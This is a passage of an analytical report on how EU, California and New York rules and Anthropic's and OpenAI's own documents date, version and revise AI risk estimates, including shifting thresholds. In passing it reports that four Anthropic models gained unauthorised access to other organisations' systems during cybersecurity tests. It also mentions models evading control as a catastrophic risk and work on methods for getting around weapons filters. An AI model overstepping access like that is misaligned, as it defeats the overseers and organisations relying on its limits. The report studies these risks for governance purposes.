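However, software can alert the developer that an assumption has failed and mark the top-level claim as under review without choosing between the two figures. That alert would have been correct in April 2025 whether the true risk was 0.3% or 1.5%. Denney and Pai allow for this, since they expect some changes to become tasks for people.

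People can decide not to act on an alert, as the committee at Moody's did with the coding error. Treating the claim as unsupported until somebody settles the doubt makes an alert harder to ignore, but a large safety case will nearly always have some open doubts. If each one blocked a release, staff would soon stop recording them. Barrett and colleagues suggest dealing first with the doubts that would most damage the top-level claim, are most likely to be justified and take the least effort to resolve. They also accept that people will sometimes override a calculated confidence figure, and want them to justify it when they do. Others can examine the decision if the override is recorded with a name, a date and a reason.

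It also seems sensible to give software more freedom to tighten restrictions than to loosen them. Software could restrict access to a model as soon as an important indicator crosses its threshold, while only a person could decide that the claim holds again and lift the restriction. Some users would lose access for a while after a false alarm, but that is usually less harmful than leaving a dangerous model available during a long review.

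Pure arithmetic needs less supervision. After METR corrected its formula in March 2026, software could have recalculated every time horizon in a safety case and listed the claims and limits that used them. People would still have had to decide whether a model whose time horizon had dropped below a limit should lose its extra safeguards.

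## What AI laws and codes require to be dated and versioned

When an estimate in a safety case goes out of date, the developer can often decide for itself whether to act. Laws and codes in the European Union, California and New York limit that freedom by specifying when companies should revise their risk documents and what they should record when they do. US securities law also requires AI companies to describe their risks in a separate document.

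### Timelines in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Commission's AI Office checks how signatories carry out the Code.

Each signatory to the Code writes a frontier safety framework that divides most risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do. Under Measure 1.1(2)(c), it also estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other companies. The signatory must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

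Such an estimate forecasts ability, not harm. A signatory could expect to reach the next tier for cyberattacks by mid-2027 and still think a disastrous attack unlikely. But the forecast needs a date as much as any risk estimate does, and the measure doesn't require one. The next tier also changes each time a new model reaches it, so the same words in two editions of a framework can refer to different tiers.

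Measure 1.3 is much stricter about the framework as a whole. With every update, the signatory must include a version number, the date of the change, and a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. It must also assess the framework every 12 months after putting a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that staff aren't following it. Such reasons can include serious incidents, near misses, and safeguards that have become less effective.

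Suppose a signatory publishes version 1.0 in January 2026 and expects to reach the next cyber tier in "12 to 24 months", meaning between January 2027 and January 2028. In July 2026 it rewrites the chapter on staff responsibilities and publishes version 1.1 with a new date and an accurate changelog, but leaves the forecast unchanged. Someone reading version 1.1 will count from July 2026 and expect the new tier no earlier than July 2027, six months after the forecasters' earliest date.

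The signatory may have broken the Code here, because Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to keep the framework's contents, including the forecast, up to date. The AI Office would have trouble noticing, because a forecast that staff reconsidered and kept looks the same as one they copied without reconsidering.

### Forecasts for the whole industry

In March 2026, a taskforce of the Code's signatories discussed issuing industry forecasts once or twice a year. The frequency matters because, at METR's doubling time of 131 days, the longest time horizon of AI models grows about 2.6-fold in six months and 6.9-fold in a year. A company that used an annual forecast just before the next one came out would be planning with information that predates most of that growth.

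If a forecast were published regularly, several companies could cite the same dated edition in their frameworks, much as writers can cite a numbered wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But if five companies all copied that forecast, their similar timelines might seem to confirm one another. Each company would need to state in its framework how much of its estimate came from the shared forecast.

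The taskforce met again on July 17. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), the AI Office explained how companies can assess a model's risks after release from data on how people use it. The summary mentions no decision on forecasts. Participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider going further with its models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances. A decision under such a clause depends on what competitors had released at the time, so it can't be judged later without a date.

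### Model reports

By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it normally has to give the AI Office a model report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The report includes an estimate of the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The Code accepts estimates expressed in words and gives three example formats. The only numerical one pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros and has no time period.

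The Code does better on review triggers. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory states the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold, which is close to what outside reviewers wanted from Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Measure 7.6 then requires an update whenever the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Its examples are:

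- One of the conditions that the signatory listed has come true.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed or will change materially.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments cast doubt on the tests or suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

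The last of these covers changes in the evidence or the method as well as changes in the world. If researchers found that a hacking benchmark had scored models wrongly, a signatory that relied on it might have to update its report even though its model had not changed.

If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time", with no fixed limit such as the six months that credit rating agencies have. Signatories also have to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with a changelog, a version number and the date of the change.

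A signatory can skip the six-month update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report. This last exception seems a mistake, because an estimate can go out of date while the model stays the same, and a fixed deadline is most useful when no new release prompts a review. For example, Anthropic's researchers took a worse view of Claude Mythos 5 in the autumn of 2026 than in July because they had studied the same incident more closely. The general duty to update would still apply in such a case, but only if the company noticed the problem and considered it material.

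An update doesn't necessarily refresh every estimate either. The Code requires a full risk assessment for each update, but under Measure 1.2 signatories need not repeat the parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". This avoids pointless work, but it also means that a November report can contain a cyber estimate from May and a biological one from October. The changelog will list the change to the biological estimate, but it need not record whether anyone reconsidered the cyber estimate.

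### What signatories have to keep

Signatories keep documentation of a model's design, tests and safeguards for at least ten years after putting the model on the market. They keep documentation of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the documentation, whichever is later. They also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can show the AI Office how they followed the Code.

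Ten years is long enough for most purposes, but signatories have to keep this documentation up to date, and a company could do so by overwriting the old file. Neither retention rule mentions superseded frameworks or model reports. The AI Office should have its own series of these documents, since signatories give it access to each update within five business days of approving it. The public may have access to much less, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce a risk. The Code describes a model report summary as including the results and safeguards in broad terms, without mentioning the version number or changelog.

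Another part of the Code gives companies a good reason to keep old estimates. Signatories have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the Code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the uncertainties the margin should allow for. A company can measure that accuracy only if it has its earlier estimates, the dates it made them and the periods they covered.

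### California

California's SB 53 is binding law. Most of its duties apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and train models with very large amounts of computing power. *California SB 53* (2025), the law's text in the AGORA archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds: help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition specifies the amount of harm but no time period or minimum probability.

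A large developer must publish a framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so the public may spend up to a month reading a framework that the company has already changed. The law doesn't require the company to number versions, list changes, or keep the old text online. A reader who has only the new framework and its justification would know why the company changed something but might not be able to find every change. The company doesn't have to announce changes that aren't material, though several small changes can together amount to a large one.

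Estimates are more likely to appear in the transparency report, which a developer publishes when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report includes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. The report must give the model's release date but doesn't have to date the assessments. SB 53 doesn't require a new report when only the evidence changes, so the summary of a two-year-old assessment can stay unchanged until the developer substantially modifies the model. The developer's own framework describes when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report.

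The most frequent deadline concerns models that a company uses internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing to the office, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from such use. The law sets no maximum age for the assessment itself. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't check how old the assessments are.

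SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about how they follow their own frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

To apply that exception, a court would need to know what the developer knew when it made the statement. Suppose a developer lists a safeguard in February and discovers in April that it had never covered some users, as happened with Anthropic's filters. The February statement was wrong but may have been honest and reasonable, whereas repeating it in May would be neither honest nor reasonable. If the developer recorded what evidence it had on each date, it can use that record to defend the February statement, and a court could use the same record to see that the developer knew the May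 statement was wrong. The ban only concerns making statements and doesn't mention correcting one that is already public, whereas US courts expect companies to correct what they have told investors.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act has already had two versions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one, so a copy saved in January 2026 is out of date. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

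The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shares much of its wording with California's law. A large developer must review its framework every year, publish material changes with a justification within 30 days, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. The Act also has the same ban on misleading statements, with the same exception. Both states require a developer that redacts a published document to keep the redacted information for five years, but this doesn't require it to keep old versions of documents it published in full.

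New York's rules are stricter than California's in some ways. A developer that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, whereas in California it can set a reasonable schedule itself. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, while California allows 15 days after discovery.

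New York also requires a "current" disclosure statement from every large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the statement's information changes materially. This is the only document in either law that expires. It must list the company's names, addresses, owners and contact people, but it doesn't have to include anything about risk. A change in the developer's risk rating therefore doesn't require a renewal, though a change of contact might.

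Both states give legal force to promises about dating by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. In New York, a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company wrote Anthropic's coverage-date rule into its framework, ignoring the rule could be a violation. Making such promises enforceable might also discourage companies from promising more than the minimum.

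### Anthropic's securities filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public has to warn investors of the risks, whether or not an AI law applies to it. Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to the SEC on October 26, 2026, the date on its cover. The prospectus, the part addressed to investors, leaves its own date blank and includes a notice that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

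Anthropic's IPO filing has an unusually long risk section. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that it takes up nearly a third of the filing's 335 pages. A chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at about 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's had.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes warnings that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline". None of the warnings about catastrophe that Nolan and Mills quote includes a probability, a time period or a named source. They aren't risk estimates, because a statement that something could happen is true whether the probability is 0.01% or 25%.

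This makes them hard to compare with Anthropic's other statements. In August, the company rated the misalignment risk from its models as "low" as of July 15. The filing's warning seems to concern advanced AI in general, including future systems, so it doesn't contradict that rating, but an investor who reads both has to work this out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thinks the company is playing down the danger. Passive wording also hides who holds the belief, which a reader needs to know to trace it to a source.

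News reports have supplied numbers that the quoted warnings lack. Nolan adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but doesn't say when he gave that range or what period it covers. A careless reader could mistake it for an October 2026 figure, or for one from the filing. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. That estimate has an approximate date but also doesn't specify a period.

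The filing is more definite about past incidents. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their tasks. The four apparently include the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's July search missed.

Anthropic can amend the filing before it takes effect. Mowshowitz expects the next amendment to add the share price and third-quarter results. Investors can tell that those results are missing because quarters end on known dates, but they have no similar way to tell whether a warning about AI reflects what the company knew in June or in October.

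The filing is vague partly because it is meant to warn people who might lose money on the shares. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the risks to everyone else. That prospectus would be a natural place for dated estimates, but it would add little to the first if its warnings were also undated.

### Comparing the documents with the estimates

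| Document | Is the document dated? | Is each estimate dated? | Is its source version named? | What triggers revision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU framework | Yes: date, version number and changelog with each update | Not required | Not required, but assumptions are | A material problem, or 12 months for an assessment |
| EU model report | Yes: date, version number and changelog with each update | Not required | Not required, but a description of the tests is | A material problem or change, or usually six months for the most capable models |
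| California and New York frameworks | No explicit requirement | Not required | Not required | A yearly review, and any criteria the developer sets |
| California and New York transparency reports | Only the model's release date | Not required | Not required | A new or substantially modified model |
| California and New York internal-use summaries | No explicit requirement | Not required | Not required | Three months, or another schedule |
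| New York disclosure statement | Has to be current | No estimates required | No estimates required | A material change, a new owner, or two years |
| Anthropic's securities filing | Filing date given, prospectus date blank | Not in the warnings that Nolan and Mills quote | Not in those warnings | Amendments before it takes effect |

The Code requires fuller versioning of documents than of the estimates inside them. The gap is smaller in the two states' laws, but only because they require so little versioning of anything. They mostly set deadlines for reviewing, publishing or sending a document.

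When the invented hacking panel's median rises from 2% to 6%, a developer that had relied on the 2% would probably have to update its model report under the Code, because the new median suggests that the old assessment was materially inaccurate. The updated report would have a new date and version number, and a changelog explaining the change. But the developer would not have to state in either report when the panel answered. In California, the developer would have published its summary with the model, and the new median would not require it to publish another.

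An estimate can be older than the document it appears in, so the document's date may not be the estimate's date. The Code does not require companies to redo every estimate for each edition, and under the state laws a quarterly summary can describe an older assessment.

Under the same rules, signatories of the Code report the start and end dates of each serious incident, and both states ask for the date of each critical incident. The drafters could also have asked for a date and method version with each risk estimate, as EU law already does for credit ratings.

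Regulators may be able to close much of the gap without new legislation. Measure 7.3 of the Code requires a model report to include the results of the risk analysis and "any information relevant to understanding them". An estimate's date seems to fit that description, especially since the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its purpose, so the AI Office could reasonably tell signatories to include it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York financial regulator's rulemaking power under the RAISE Act as broad. It also warns that both states' laws could conflict with a presidential order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome. It would be hard to argue that a requirement to date estimates is a burden.

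## What AI companies' own documents record

The laws and codes largely leave it to companies to date individual estimates, so readers depend on what each company chooses to record. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a framework for severe risks, and Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. OpenAI's newest framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets California's law and the EU Code. The table compares the documents as they stood on December 5, 2026.

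| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic: August risk report | OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | 3.4 | None, only the month | None in the text |
| Date | Effective July 8, 2026 | Published August 14, 2026 | None in the text; announced May 28, 2026 |
| Changelog | Covers all nine versions | A section on policy changes since the last report | Promised for material updates |
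| Old versions | On the website, five with redlines | February report also online | No promise to keep them |
| Coverage date or evidence cutoff | Requires each risk report to have a coverage date, at most 30 days before publication | Coverage date of July 15 | Neither mentioned |
| Models assessed | None named | Mythos 5, an internal "Model 2" and others | None named |
| Source of any probability | Gives none | Company judgement, in words | Gives none |
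| Next review | No fixed date | Next report due within six months | At least every 12 months |

None of the three gives a numerical probability of catastrophe. OpenAI says it currently estimates the "severity and probability of harm" for three of its four risk categories, but its framework contains only tiers of ability, not any numbers it may have put on those probabilities.

### Nine versions of one policy

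Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, none for the next nine months, and then five between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The policy changed four times between the February and August risk reports, so anyone comparing the ratings in those reports also has to compare version 3.0 of the policy with version 3.4. Each redline shows only the changes from one version to the next.

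Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and to log the differences. California allows 30 days for publication after a material change.

The quality of Anthropic's policy change log varies. For version 2.0, Anthropic wrote eleven headed paragraphs on what had changed and why. For version 3.0, which replaced the whole policy, it wrote two sentences, one of which links to an explanation elsewhere. In May 2026, the version list on Anthropic's website also had no redline for version 3.0. A full log entry is more useful for a complete rewrite because a redline would be hard to read. Anthropic does explain the main change in the policy's introduction, which is that it no longer commits to reducing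 its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors do.

A log entry can also be accurate without showing whether a rule became stricter or weaker. In the entry for version 2.2, Anthropic states which kinds of insider its security standard excluded before and after the change, so readers can see that the standard became weaker. The entry for version 3.3 describes a new threshold for novel weapons as an attempt to "better track the threat model of concern", but gives neither the old wording nor the new.

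Anthropic has so far kept every version of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, but in the policy it promises to maintain only the current one. It does promise to keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals. Extending that promise to the policy would require no change to Anthropic's current practice.

The date on the policy's web page does not reliably show when the policy last changed. Anthropic last updated the page on December 2, 2026, but version 3.4 of the policy dates from July. The company also uses the page to announce other documents, such as a revised procedure for staff who report breaches. The rules that apply can also change while the text stays the same. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.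 The version number stayed at 3.4, so a record of which rules were in force also needs the activation date.

Terms have changed meaning between versions too. In 2023, Anthropic used "AI Safety Level", or ASL, for both models and the safeguards around them. From October 2024, it used the term only for safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has used the term only for safeguards on existing models and no longer to define what future models will need. An "ASL-3 model" in a 2023 article and "ASL-3 protections" in a 2026 report therefore refer to different things.

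### Reports between the reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, rather than with every model, and publishes analyses of single models in between. It must publish such an analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those earlier models.

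The April 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview has a section on observations that could change its assessment, which most risk documents lack. Readers can check later whether any of those observations have been made. The report has at least two editions, and the later one is a page longer. A page reference therefore needs to include the edition, because page 56 contains the start of the overall risk assessment in the earlier edition and a section on lesser routes to disaster in the later one.

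System cards increasingly depend on other documents. Anthropic's September 1 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated alignment risk "low" and referred readers to the August risk report for the reasoning. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the November card for the next models presents alignment risk as a change from an earlier analysis. This avoids repetition and shows readers what is new. But if Anthropic revises the earlier analysis, as it revised its February weapons rating, the later cards will also need checking, and readers won't be able to tell this from the covers.

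A model's name may not be enough to identify what Anthropic assessed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. An estimate of the weapons risk from Fable therefore doesn't apply to Mythos. The August report also covers two unreleased models that it calls Model 1 and Model 2. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The Next Web adds that Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. If Anthropic releases a descendant of Model 2 under another name, outsiders will have trouble connecting it with these results.

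Even a developer's own system cards can mix up versions. A day after releasing its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from Claude Opus 4.6. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 described a new way of grading one benchmark, but the published scores came from runs without that change. Anthropic corrected this on June 25. In the same card's changelog, it also clarified that certain concerns about the models' welfare applied to an earlier version of the safeguards. These errors are small, and Anthropic deserves credit for logging them, but they show how easily a result becomes attached to the wrong model or method.

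Anthropic's ratings come from staff judgement, and the August misalignment rating of "low" does not show how divided the staff were. Before publishing the August report, the company gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented what Anthropic knew. In a 24-minute review, which Anthropic published, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A forecasting panel would normally publish the spread of its answers, but readers of the August rating have to learn of the dispute from the model's review.

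Anthropic's best-dated forecasts concern its own work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the company's former goals in their original wording. One goal, set on February 19, 2026, was to build a method that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 1, 2027. It completed the goal on October 6 and removed it from the Roadmap on October 19.

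That entry has an elicitation date, a horizon, a verbal probability and an outcome. With a few dozen entries like it, anyone could check how often Anthropic achieves goals in which it has "moderate confidence". Estimates of catastrophic risk can't be scored this way, but the company could still record an elicitation date and a horizon for each one.

### When the threshold moves

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from "significantly help" to "functionally substitute" in version 3.3, effective May 26, 2026. This change is the clearest problem for anyone comparing the company's documents over time.

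In version 3.4, Anthropic explains the new wording. To meet the threshold, a model must enable a well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities, to design and deploy a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team must also be one that, with only the best AI of 2023, would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The threshold is therefore defined relative to a specific year.

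An invented example shows what the change does to a series of results. Suppose such a team would need five years and a specialist without AI, and a company assesses three models in turn:

| Model | Time the team needs | Specialist still needed? | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, assessed in April | 3 years | Yes | Met | Not met |
| B, assessed in July | 2 years | Yes | Met | Not met |
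| C, assessed in December | 1 year | No | Met | Met |

If the company changes its threshold in May and applies whichever is current, it reports "met" for A and "not met" for B. A reader would think the danger had fallen, although B is the more helpful model. The series never falls if either threshold is used throughout.

Anthropic admitted in the August report that its current models may provide significant uplift, so a reader can infer that those models might well have met the old threshold. To complete the comparison, Anthropic would also have to judge the February models by the new threshold, as METR did when it ran old models on its new tasks.

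The phrase "significantly help" still appears elsewhere in the policy, in the threshold for known weapons, where it applies to people with only a basic technical background. Someone who searches version 3.4 for the old wording will find it and may conclude that nothing has changed.

The new threshold can reasonably be defended because it is easier to judge whether a team still needs a particular kind of specialist than whether a model would "significantly help" the team. That phrase could describe a good search engine, and two honest assessors could disagree about whether it applies. Mowshowitz accepts that replacing a specialist is the main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model that made a team's existing specialist three times as productive could be very dangerous without replacing anyone.

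The threshold for automated research has changed more often. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". By July, the policy had no entry-level threshold. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

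Anthropic defines the acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, which means two years of progress in one. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold a year, so that together they improve ninefold. At double the rate, the yearly improvement is:

*9 × 9 = 81-fold*

The wording in version 3.0 could also have meant doubling researchers' productivity, a reading that version 3.1 ruled out. That would be a much lower bar, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

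Under version 3.4, AI crosses the threshold only if it doubles the rate of progress compared with a world without it, and the resulting rate is also double the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to research. Suppose a shortage of chips would have cut progress from ninefold to threefold a year, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the rate, since two years of threefold progress would be needed to match one year of ninefold progress (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic doesn't count this as crossing the threshold because the two effects might go on cancelling out, in which case, it argues, progress wouldn't accelerate.

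The weak point in this argument is that a shortage can end. If chips became plentiful again and the tools still doubled the rate, progress would jump to 81-fold. AI's share of the work could therefore become very large without any warning in the measured rate. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. A statement that a model is "below the threshold for automated research" has a different meaning under each of three versions of the policy: the one from early February, version 3.0 and version 3.4.

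### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2023) published the first edition of its Preparedness Framework, labelled "Beta", on December 18, 2023. AGORA, an archive independent of OpenAI, holds a copy. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is marked "Version 2" and dated April 15, 2025, so readers can tell the two apart.

The Frontier Governance Framework is harder to date. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28, 2026, but the text of the framework does not include the date. If OpenAI replaces the file, someone with a saved copy will have to work out which edition it is. This is easy to fix. OpenAI's document is the public summary of its full framework, and the Code already requires a version number and date with each update of the full framework.

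OpenAI now uses two frameworks. It describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and warns that this framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the newer Frontier Governance Framework, which sets its threshold for severe harm at roughly the same level as California's law. A writer who cites "OpenAI's framework" for a risk level has to specify which one, just as a writer on Anthropic has to distinguish its policy from its compliance documents.

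Companies can also drop a risk from one document and restore it in another. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk after its April 2025 revision. Harmful manipulation is one of the four categories in the May 2026 framework, but OpenAI calls its approach to it exploratory and defines no tiers for it. The record of OpenAI's assessments of manipulation from 2023 to 2026 therefore has a gap, which reflects choices about what each document covers and is little evidence about the risk itself.

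OpenAI promises to publish a changelog and its reasons within 30 days of a material update. Because the promise covers only material changes, an edited file with no new log entry could mean OpenAI judged the edit minor or forgot to log it. Anthropic avoids this ambiguity by noting even typo corrections.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code's exception is narrower because it also requires the model's tendencies and access to tools to be unchanged. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists riskier uses and integrations among its reasons for updating a report, so the difference may only be imprecise wording. One test would be whether OpenAI updates the report on a model that has gained access to company email since the last report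 but is otherwise unchanged.

OpenAI's middle tier for chemical and biological threats covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons also uses a dated baseline, the best AI models of 2023. The companies apply these baselines to different kinds of attacker, but the dates alone would make their conclusions hard to compare, because a model could offer a large improvement on the tools of 2021 and a smaller one on the AI of 2023. Fixing the year is still a good idea, because if the baseline moved forward with each release, every new model would look like a modest improvement on the last, however dangerous the series had become.

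### Late and quiet changes

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced the autonomy testing tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Some of its tests did not use basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason in writing before answering. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin the policy required.

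Anthropic said that the four problems it had found all posed minimal risk, and that the delay had allowed better tests. It also said the policy was ambiguous about whether replacing the tasks required an amendment. That may be true, but a reader who relied on the policy in those months would have had the wrong description of the tests. In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the policy to resolve the problem. For example, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

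*Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, a later complaint from outside the company, argues that Anthropic published its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview later than its policy required. The policy called for a discussion when Anthropic released a model significantly more capable than those in its last risk report, and the company agreed in the model's system card that Mythos Preview qualified. Whether the analysis was late depends on when the model was publicly deployed. The post infers from the system card that Anthropic considered the model publicly deployed by the announcement on April 7.

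Seven weeks after that announcement, Anthropic revised its rules on these analyses in version 3.3. In version 3.4, the rule for internal models has a 30-day limit, while the rule for public models applies "when we publicly deploy a model". The second rule would be easier to enforce if Anthropic recorded a deployment date for each model, including the date the first outside customers got access.

### Learning or loosening

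Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", and some of its revisions seem to have come from experience. Staff found that a three-month cycle pushed them to run tests often instead of improving them. The definition of automated research could be read in several ways, and Anthropic fixed the ambiguities as people pointed them out. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found OpenAI's second version clearer than its first about how tests and safeguards fit together. A company that never revised a policy from 2023 would be applying rules written for much weaker models.

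The same histories also support a less generous reading, that Anthropic loosened its commitments when they were about to apply. On May 14, 2025, it weakened its security standard on insiders, the same month it first deployed models with the biological filters that belong to that level of protection. It argued that attackers were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees were in a position to steal it. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have made it before the standard was about to apply. Anthropic also removed the entry-level threshold for automated research within five months of admitting that it was struggling to rule that level out.

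Observers disagree most about version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in the first version to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In version 3.0, it replaced that commitment with recommendations for the whole industry and narrower promises that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the promises Anthropic broke.

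Admitting that a commitment no longer holds is better than quietly ignoring it, but people who planned around the commitment have still lost something. Similarly, in the Quaker Oats case, investors were still using a guideline that the company had abandoned.

The direction of the 2026 changes suggests that experience only partly explains them. Anthropic has mostly added duties to report, such as risk reports, disclosure of redactions and the Trust's power to request an outside review, and has mostly narrowed its duties to act. There are exceptions, such as its promise to give fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. But if the changes came only from experience, one would expect the company to find more often that a threshold had been too lenient.

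Mowshowitz expects any leading AI company to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it stays below the threshold. If he is right, written thresholds are a weaker guide to a company's behaviour than they appear, and an estimate that assumes a particular threshold will trigger particular safeguards is less reliable. He would let companies relax their rules, since they would otherwise never adopt strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for doing so when a release is pending.

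A company learns most about a threshold when a model comes close to it, which is also when the company has the most to gain from moving it. The timing of a change therefore can't show which of these led to it. A company could reduce the suspicion that it acted out of self-interest by applying the old threshold to the model that prompted the revision, publishing that model's result under both versions, and relying on the new threshold alone starting with the next model.

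## A record for each estimate, and the objections to it

A company can publish a model's result under both an old and a new threshold only if someone kept a record of how it reached the old one. An estimate record is the set of dates, versions, assumptions and review terms that stays with a single risk estimate wherever people quote it. The twelve fields below are an illustration, not an existing standard. Many of them already exist outside AI safety in PROV, a standard for recording where data and documents come from, and EPSS, which forecasts attacks on software.

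| Field | What it contains | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | The harm, its size and its stated likelihood | EPSS: attackers exploit a particular software flaw |
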